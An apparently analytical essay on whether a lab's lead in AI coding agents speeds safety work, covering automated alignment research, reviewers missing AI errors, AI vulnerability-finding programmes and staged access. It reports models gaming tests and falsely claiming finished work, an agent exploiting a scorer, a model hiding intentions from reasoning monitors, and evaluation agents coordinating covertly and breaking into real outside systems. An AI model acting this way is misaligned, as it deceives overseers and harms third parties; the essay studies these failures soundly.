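Human researchers make the same kinds of mistake, so an argument against automation must also explain why AI mistakes would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI mistakes will be harder to find, mainly because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. People also want approval, and some bad papers pass peer review because they are well written, but nobody trains a scientist on thousands of graded attempts.

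This argument doesn't establish that AI research will contain more mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say only that, after review, it could contain more errors than equivalent human research. If reviewers would notice 90 of every 100 errors, and training removes those 90, the research is much better than before. But reviewers can't find the ten remaining errors, so a reader who sees nothing wrong may trust the work completely.

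AI mistakes may also be strange. An agent that builds a test for scheming might give the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A person would probably not do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes because they had the same training, while human researchers in different places at least have some chance of correcting one another. Both problems get worse as the amount of work grows, because reviewers with hundreds of AI papers to read will hurry.

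Alignment research may also become harder to automate at later stages. Agents now work towards measures that people designed, such as the share of the performance gap recovered in the April study. If agents design the measures themselves, a flaw in one could spread to all the research that relies on it. The arguments for aligning a superintelligence may well use concepts that no human can follow, which would make review impossible, but this has little bearing on the next few generations of coding agents.

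The paper cites figures from the developers' own safety reports as evidence that models already make mistakes on difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misreport their work when they can't do it honestly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on their research. They are much weaker evidence about errors that escape notice, because the developers knew the tasks were impossible and so knew that any claim of success was false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the models' errors are still fairly easy to catch.

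They cite no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss AI errors and human errors, which their claim needs. They do propose some experiments that would help. One team could have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team tried to find them with AI help. Agents could also work on problems that researchers solved after the agents' training data ended, so that their answers could be checked against known ones. Until somebody runs tests like these, the claim that AI errors will be harder to spot remains a plausible prediction.

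Griffin's note adds little independent support to the argument in the institute's paper. He contributed substantially to the paper, which cites the note, and three of the paper's four authors commented on his draft.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks it applies to only part of alignment research. He sorts research by how people judge the results. Some research, famously including capabilities research, aims to raise a score. Much more resembles ordinary science, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are fuzzier than a score, but biologists and physicists have answered them well enough to make steady progress because they can run another experiment. Mathematicians can check proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, people can't run an experiment or check a proof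 before they have to decide, so they can only think and argue. His clearest example is philosophy, which has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than science or mathematics.

The category depends on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought the idea took. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as ordinary science because astronomers could test its predictions.

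By this standard, much alignment research is ordinary science. In one experiment Carlsmith cites, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways. In another, researchers penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it learned to hide them but kept cheating. Carlsmith thinks this kind of research is unusually easy to do well. Researchers can copy a model, look inside it and rerun experiments at computer speed, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The experiments also often need much less computing power than capabilities research, although this would change if researchers had to retrain large models from scratch to see whether scheming went away.

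Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new dangers, working out what it means for a system to be an agent, and proposing ways to control AI systems that nobody can build yet. Carlsmith expects this kind of research to be the hardest to evaluate, though he doesn't think automating it is hopeless. He finds current models useful for philosophy, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

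His main proposal is to automate the empirical part first and use it to check the rest. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on methods for judging work that people can't easily judge themselves. A few would look like this:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed.
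- Train a model on easy problems, check whether it does well on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't.

The first two experiments test scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge difficult work. In one version, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Another breaks a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods will be enough for a safety assessment, because some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on one another.

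They have a similar objection to relying on a model's success with easier problems. If people can't mark the hardest problems, they can't confirm that success carries over to them. A model that has learned to give answers people like, instead of correct ones, might pass every problem people can mark and fail the rest. Carlsmith would study in much greater depth how such learning carries over, and look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. That could work, but neither side has shown how well.

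Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an automated alignment researcher as good as top human experts without major conceptual advances. But he also says that judging whether such a system is safe is partly a conceptual task, because the overall safety assessment requires somebody to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Even if agents can do nearly all the experiments, each new generation of systems still needs this assessment before anyone can use it safely.

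Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have commercial reasons to solve the same problem in other fields, but he sees limits to this even if they solve it in time. A company can rerun a capabilities experiment spoiled by poor judgement, but a similar mistake in a safety assessment may be impossible to undo. Companies might also get good fuzzy work out of AI by training much more powerful models on crisp tasks until the skill carries over, and those models would themselves be more dangerous.

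### Whether volume can replace judgement

Researchers use the word "taste" for a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and current models are widely thought to lack it. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that this lack may matter less than people expect. If agents can run many experiments cheaply, they might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would find by choosing well, and might succeed in directions that the researcher would have abandoned. The study offers some support for this, since the agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap after 800 combined hours, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers.

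Running many experiments can make up for poor taste in choosing what to try, but not for poor judgement about what worked. An agent with a reliable score can try 150 ideas to find one good one. If there is no such score, someone has to read all 150 results, and if the score is flawed, more experiments create more chances for the wrong thing to score well. In the April study, one task was to predict whether a piece of code was correct. An agent realised it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer, which raised its score but taught the researchers nothing about supervising strong models. Anthropic caught this, disqualified the entry, and concluded that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods.

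Anthropic chose the April problem partly because it was unusually crisp and partly because solving it might help with fuzzier ones. If agents found a way for weak models to supervise stronger ones across many subjects, researchers could use the same method to train agents on tasks that people can supervise only weakly, such as planning a research project. The choice was sensible, but the agents' methods did not carry over reliably to new data.

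Researchers can also turn fuzzy work into crisp work by building better measures. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but its August study was possible because people had already made benchmarks for deception, sycophancy and other failures. Ten years ago there was no deception score for an agent to improve. Each new measure adds to what agents can do for safety, and the number of measures available may limit the uplift more than the agents' skill does.

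Capabilities research also needs taste. Choosing which large training run to pay for is a fuzzy decision, and OpenAI's staff hand very little of their planning to agents. For now, agents' weak judgement limits the automation of both kinds of research, and the difference between them may be small. That difference should grow as agents take over more decisions, because a bad decision in capabilities research eventually leads to a lower score, a higher bill or a lost customer. This feedback can take months and be expensive, so the advantage for capabilities is probably smaller than it seems.

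The experiments so far don't settle how far the advantage extends. In the April and August studies, the agents succeeded on scored problems, the easiest of Carlsmith's categories, which is weak evidence that they can do alignment research that resembles ordinary science. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing that and got a poor result, but they tested only two questions, neither chosen to represent alignment.

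### How much alignment work is crisp

The size of the disadvantage depends on how much of alignment research is crisp, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. The nearest thing is Leike's remark on X, when the April study came out, that "most alignment research is not very crisp" and takes taste to evaluate. Anthropic similarly said in its announcement that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat as the one in the study. Both have an interest in automating the work, which makes these admissions more credible, but neither gave a number. Carlsmith says that "lots" of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which could mean almost any share.

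How much agents speed up safety work depends heavily on how much of it is crisp. If agents do crisp tasks ten times as fast and don't help with the rest, safety work goes 1.4 times as fast when 30% of it is crisp and 3.6 times as fast when 80% is. In the earlier example, safety work needs eight years and the dangerous system is five years away. If agents made capabilities progress just 20% faster, they would have to speed up slightly more than half of safety work tenfold for it to be finished in time. If they doubled the pace of capabilities research, they would have to speed up about three quarters. These figures are too pessimistic if agents also help with fuzzy work, as they surely do to some extent, for example by finding relevant papers or criticising a draft.

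The share would be hard to measure because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, even tasks that look crisp contain many small decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to create, how to interpret an ambiguous conversation and what to report. Most of these decisions probably matter little, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones do, and people who check them all save much less time.

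The hours a task takes are also a poor guide to its importance. A large research programme might spend hundreds of thousands of agent-hours on experiments and only a few weeks of staff time on the final safety assessment, but a serious mistake in that assessment could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

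## Security work, where the same skill serves defence and attack

Security work suffers less from the problem of judgement. When an agent reports a flaw in a program, someone can run the program and test whether the flaw lets an intruder in. Bowkis and colleagues would call that a crisp task, and coding agents are very good at such tasks. But easy checking helps attackers too, because they can test their results in the same way. Defensive work therefore competes with attack as well as with capabilities research.

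A developer that leads in coding will also build models that can find and exploit software flaws, whether or not it intends to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better at this than all but the best human experts. It attributed the ability to the model's skill at coding and reasoning. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

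Most of this work protects browsers, banks and power grids. It is valuable, but it does little to make AI systems pursue what people intend, so a developer could greatly improve the world's software and still finish its alignment research too late.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

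Access to the model makes software safer only after someone finds a flaw, confirms that it is real and serious, writes a patch, and gets users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report on the project, states that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Earlier in the year, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026). A tenfold speedup is large for any kind of safety work, but this figure comes from the partners' own reports and covers only the first step, finding the bugs.

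Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

Software maintainers have been less impressed. It is easy to check whether a program misbehaves, but deciding whether the misbehaviour matters takes judgement. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone else has already reported it, or if the maintainer will probably never fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code.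 The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The numbers fall steeply after that. Anthropic publishes a running count of its models' findings in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the count covered a year of findings at every level of severity.

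| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Many reports were recent, so the share should rise. But roughly 28,000 candidates had neither gone through review by outside firms nor gone straight to a maintainer. The firms completed their 6,376 reviews in a year at most, and even at twice that pace they would need more than two years to clear the backlog. They review the most serious findings first, which makes the delay less dangerous.

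Outsiders can't fully check these figures. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its count of 629. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, complained that Anthropic withheld too much detail and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it means that Anthropic is the main source of evidence for its own success.

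Patching is slow partly because volunteers maintain much open-source software. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can move faster. Over three weeks that spring, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. In October, Anthropic said Google had patched all 62 of the Chrome flaws it had catalogued from Anthropic's reports (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*).

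Even so, Glasswing's partners find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported just over 9,300 patches, with data from only 33 organisations. One patch can fix several flaws, so the two figures don't give an exact rate.

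There is no comparable count for the last step, when users install the patch. Anthropic warns that a patch on its list may not have reached many users, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Installation can take a long time in critical infrastructure, where new software is hard to deploy.

### What the same skill does for attackers

AI may speed up more of an attacker's work than a defender's, because attackers don't have to write a patch or persuade users to install it. Suppose that finding a flaw used to be 60% of the work of finding and fixing it, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, defenders then close flaws about 2.2 times as fast. If finding flaws and turning them into working attacks is 90% of an attacker's work, the same tenfold speedup makes attackers about 5.3 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but defenders do have more steps that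 depend on other people.

Attackers also need only one flaw that defenders missed. If a program has ten serious flaws and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one remains. The attacker still has to find it, but AI has made that much easier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' ability to attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one, which suggested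 to AISI that the gains were not limited to one company's models.

These networks are easier targets than a well-defended company because they have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results show that models can plan and sustain a long attack, but give less evidence of how often one would succeed against active defenders.

OpenAI reached a stronger conclusion about its own later model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classified the model as its first at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A developer has little commercial reason to overstate a danger that restricts what it can sell, although a reputation for powerful models has some value.

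Criminals are already trying to misuse models sold to the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious uses of Claude, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers only the cases Anthropic caught, so the total can't be estimated from it.

### Staged access and the length of the head start

A developer can make a general skill favour defence by giving it to defenders first, even if the model is equally good at attack. Suppose defenders with a new model need six months to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, while attackers with the same model need one month to find a flaw and use it. If both get the model on the same day, users are exposed for five months. If defenders get it five months earlier, the fixes are in place by the time attackers are ready.

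In June 2026, Anthropic widened access by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the second adds authorised test attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, which Anthropic vets together with the US government.

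OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), it lets defenders use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had not released to the public as of May.

Developers can also share a model's results without giving people access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the background. A customer submits code and receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to build an attack. This is probably the most promising form of staged access, because it reaches many more defenders at much less risk. The products still generate patches faster than people can review them, and Anthropic requires a person to approve each one.

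The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. One likely source is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

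AISI reached the lower figure by testing models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which gives the longer gap. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

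A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker who can wait a few months may therefore get a tool that is cheaper as well as unsupervised.

If the estimate held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its comparison only covered models from before the spring jump. A later joint test by the British and American governments found that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 came out less than four months after Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't contradict the estimate. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

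Rival companies may end the head start sooner. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and GPT-5.5 had already made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview. OpenAI protected defenders then by restricting its specialised model too. One developer's lead can give defenders a few weeks or months, but whether they keep that time depends on what the next developers do.

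From January 2027, Anthropic will publish details of serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic reasons that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret protects users for less time than it used to. That makes sense, but in November maintainers had patched only one in eight of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's list. If they don't speed up, attackers will sometimes learn of a flaw from Anthropic before a fix exists. Anthropic plans to agree on longer timelines where a fix is hard to deploy.

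Whether a few months is enough also depends on how many flaws are left. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that in the optimistic case, people can find and fix a "huge but finite pool of flaws". His pessimistic case concerned what would happen with every new release. Results from Firefox give some support to the pessimistic case so far, since Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws there as the previous model. If each generation of models keeps finding flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a new head start each time. Over time, developers can run these models on new code before releasing it, which should leave attackers fewer flaws to find.

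### Agents that attacked real systems

Developers test how dangerous a model is by turning off its safeguards and letting it attack a test system. In some of these tests in 2026, models reached real systems. The worst known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

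METR investigated independently and counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had asked them to harm Hugging Face, but they treated its computers as a way to do better on the test, much as agents in the alignment studies had looked for shortcuts to a higher score.

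Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet during tests that involved another company's test environment. In August AISI reported its own incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

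Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in some circumstances. Better isolation would address the operational security failure, but it would not have prevented the AISI incident, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Useful security agents need some access to real systems, so developers can't rely on isolation alone. Keeping such an agent within its instructions is an alignment problem.

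Building the best hacking tool led to these incidents, which harmed outsiders as well as the companies. Both companies also paused some training afterwards. All of the models involved were running with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the public versions behave. But they weaken the case for staged access, which assumes that the developer can keep the model under control while only trusted people have it.

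### Protecting a laboratory's own models

A developer can also use its lead to secure its own systems. It has the new model before any partner does, owns most of the code it wants to fix, and doesn't have to wait for volunteers. The four steps should therefore go much faster inside a laboratory than for open-source software. If thieves depend on open-weight models, the laboratory also has several months to find flaws in its systems with a tool they don't yet have.

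It is hard to tell how much this has helped. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the only large figure, but does not specify how many of those issues AI found or fixed. Anthropic has also taken security measures that do not require an advanced coding model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, after the summer's incidents it cut the number of people and systems with permanent access to its models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and expanded its monitoring. In an earlier security push, it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

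A coding lead also makes the laboratory a better target. Anyone who steals the best hacking model gets it without safeguards, which ends the defenders' head start. The laboratory's own agents are also a danger, since they work inside its systems and the stronger ones are harder to contain. So the lead has to improve the laboratory's defences by more than it raises the value of what they protect, and no developer has published evidence that it does.

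Carlsmith's plan to pause until safety work catches up fails if someone steals the model and continues developing it.

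## Whether safety work needs the lead or only access

A safety researcher who wants the best coding agent can usually buy it from whoever makes it. A developer's lead therefore helps safety work only to the extent that its agent is better than the best one safety researchers could otherwise have used, and only for as long as that difference lasts.

Suppose a company's agent makes its safety team three times as fast, a rival's agent would have made the team 2.5 times as fast, and the company stays ahead for six months. In those six months the team does what would have taken it 18 months without AI. With the rival's agent it would have done 15 months' worth. The company's agent adds a year's worth of work, but only three months of that comes from having the lead.

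This assumes the rival's agent would have been just as good without a leader to follow. If rivals improve partly by copying the leader, the lead also made the rival's agent better. Safety researchers who use that agent benefit, but so does everyone who uses it for capabilities research.

### What a leader has that a customer lacks

Customers can buy access only to models a developer has released, and developers may hold back their newest models for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November assessment identified three unreleased models at Anthropic. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months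 earlier.

If those reports were accurate and applied equally to safety work, a safety team using the unreleased model would do 36 months' worth of unaided work in three months, compared with 18 months' worth using Mythos 5. But the reports came from informal polls and interviews, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Most of the claimed productivity evidently doesn't turn into faster progress. The real difference between the two models is probably much smaller than the reports imply, though it could still be larger than the difference between two rivals' public models.

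The difference in access between AI companies' staff and outside safety researchers may be growing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may make the world safer, but it also means that safety researchers at universities and non-profits can't buy Anthropic's best new models, while its own staff may be able to use them.

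Early access is only one of the advantages that people attribute to a lead, and most of them don't require being ahead.

| Advantage | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Using the best model on sale | Any customer |
| Using a model before its release | Its developer, and outsiders the developer invites |
| Studying and changing a model's internals | Any developer for its own models, and anyone for open-weight models |
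| Choosing what skills to train for | Any developer |
| Getting rivals to copy safety practices | Any respected developer, but probably the leader most of all |
| Pausing without falling behind | Only the leader |

The August alignment study illustrates the third row. Anthropic could give one of its models an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain, which no customer could have done. But a developer in second place could have run the same experiment on its own nearly finished model. The results might have been just as useful, unless the problem being studied appears only in the strongest systems. The argument for working on frontier models therefore mostly supports being near the front.

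Developers can also share some of these advantages. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research, and Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could give alignment researchers at other organisations the same kind of access to unreleased models. Their work would depend on Anthropic's permission, which is a disadvantage, but no second company would have to race for the lead.

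### How long leads last

Recent leads have been short. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched one of Mythos Preview's main achievements in simulated cyberattacks within weeks. AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones overall.

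These estimates measure different skills and mostly compare models that outsiders can test, so a company with a much stronger unreleased model could be further ahead than they suggest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

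A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If models improve at twice the old rate, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead used to. Safety researchers at the leading company then have a greater advantage over those elsewhere, but less time to use it before the next model arrives.

### What happens to the whole field

Both alignment and capabilities methods can help people outside the company that found them, so the effect of a lead on safety depends on what happens across the field. Suppose the field does 100 units of capabilities work and 5 units of safety work each year, and one developer that cares more than most about safety does 25 of the capabilities units and 2 of the safety units. These numbers are invented, but such a developer plausibly does a larger share of the world's safety work than of its capabilities work.

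| What happens | Capabilities work | Safety work | Safety work per 100 units of capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 100 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Only this developer works twice as fast | 125 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Everyone works twice as fast | 200 | 10 | 5.0 |
| This developer works twice as fast, and its rivals' capabilities work goes 20% faster | 140 | 7 | 5.0 |

If the developer keeps the tool to itself, the balance improves because more of the world's safety work than of its capabilities work gets faster. In general, the ratio of safety to capabilities work improves if

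(developer's share of safety work) × (*a* − 1) > (developer's share of capabilities work) × (*c* − 1)

*a* and *c* are the uplifts to the developer's own safety and capabilities work. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 1 and the right side is 0.25 × 1. The developer would still improve the ratio if its tool helped capabilities work somewhat more than safety work. If *c* were 1.9, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, *a* would only need to exceed about 1.6. METR attributed most but not all of that acceleration to AI, so the threshold for *a* is probably a little lower.

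This is the strongest argument for a lead, because it holds even if the tool doesn't favour safety, as long as the developer does more than its share of safety work and keeps the tool to itself. But a company that sells its coding system is mostly in the third row, where everyone works twice as fast and the ratio doesn't change. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its customers are free to use Claude for ordinary capabilities work. Keeping new models private for a few months moves the company towards the second row for that period.

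Even in the second row, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work improves by only 12%, because safety work grows by 40% and capabilities work by 25%. In the earlier timing example, the ratio had to improve by 60%.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous AI arrives when the whole field has done enough capabilities work. If companies work largely in secret, it arrives when the leading company has done enough. The tool then doubles the leader's capabilities work, while the safety work available to the leader grows 40%, from 5 units to 7. Safety work grows faster than the leader's capabilities work only if the leader's share of safety work times (*a* − 1) exceeds *c* − 1. With *c* at 2 and a 40% share, the tool has to make the developer's safety work more than 3.5 times as fast. Whether the developer looks helpful or harmful can therefore depend on how much companies learn from one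 another.

### What leaks to rivals

In the last row of the table, the ratio returns to its starting value if rivals' capabilities work goes only 20% faster because they copy or chase the leader, and their safety work gains nothing. Nobody has measured the actual size of this spillover, but there is evidence that the leader's progress helps its rivals.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, reuse efficiency gains that someone else has proven, buy the same training data more cheaply, steal secrets or read what the leaders publish. The estimate depends on guesses about what Chinese companies would have done alone, but it suggests that following saves them about seven months.

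Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint adds that these probably include AI companies training their models on Claude's answers. Revenue in the first nine months was $33 billion, so customers breaking the terms may have paid around $2 billion, though some of them may have broken rules unrelated to training on Claude's answers.

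Anthropic also withheld most of METR's best evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked giving other developers a roadmap to go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive, which is not a safety reason.

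Safety work can spread in the same way. Anthropic published the code for both of its studies of automated alignment research, so any rival can use it. If rivals' safety work also went 20% faster in the example, the total would be 7.6 units and the ratio 5.4, better than with no AI help. A leader can therefore do some good by publishing its safety methods while keeping its capabilities methods secret. Separating the two is much harder with a coding agent, because the same product helps with both kinds of work.

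### What developers spend on safety

The argument for a lead assumes that the developer will spend the gain on safety. OpenAI made the clearest public commitment of this kind in 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its budget never came close to 20%. His sources were anonymous, and OpenAI's announcement gave outsiders no way to check whether it kept the promise.

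Anthropic's figures are more recent but incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If safety received 6% of that spending throughout, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July, it got roughly $350 million. That is a lot for alignment research, and about a seventh of what Anthropic spent running Claude for customers.

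Anthropic faces considerable commercial pressure to keep that share small. It says that customers want more computing power than it has. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them, so chips that it gives to safety researchers could often have earned money elsewhere. Chips used for capabilities research could have too, but that research can lead to better products later. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among these uses.

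Outside investors have limited power over Anthropic, because its seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint. But the company's plans still depend heavily on faster capabilities research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz is a critic of the race between AI companies, and a prospectus has to list whatever might go wrong, so his reading may overstate how committed the company is.

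More recently, Anthropic has moved people as well as money. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported in November that the company had reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that most of the moves were still under way, with dozens of engineers already in their new jobs and more than 100 others to follow. Neither article gives the number who stayed on capabilities. If agents do more and more of the research, the number of chips each side has will matter more than the number of people.

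### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

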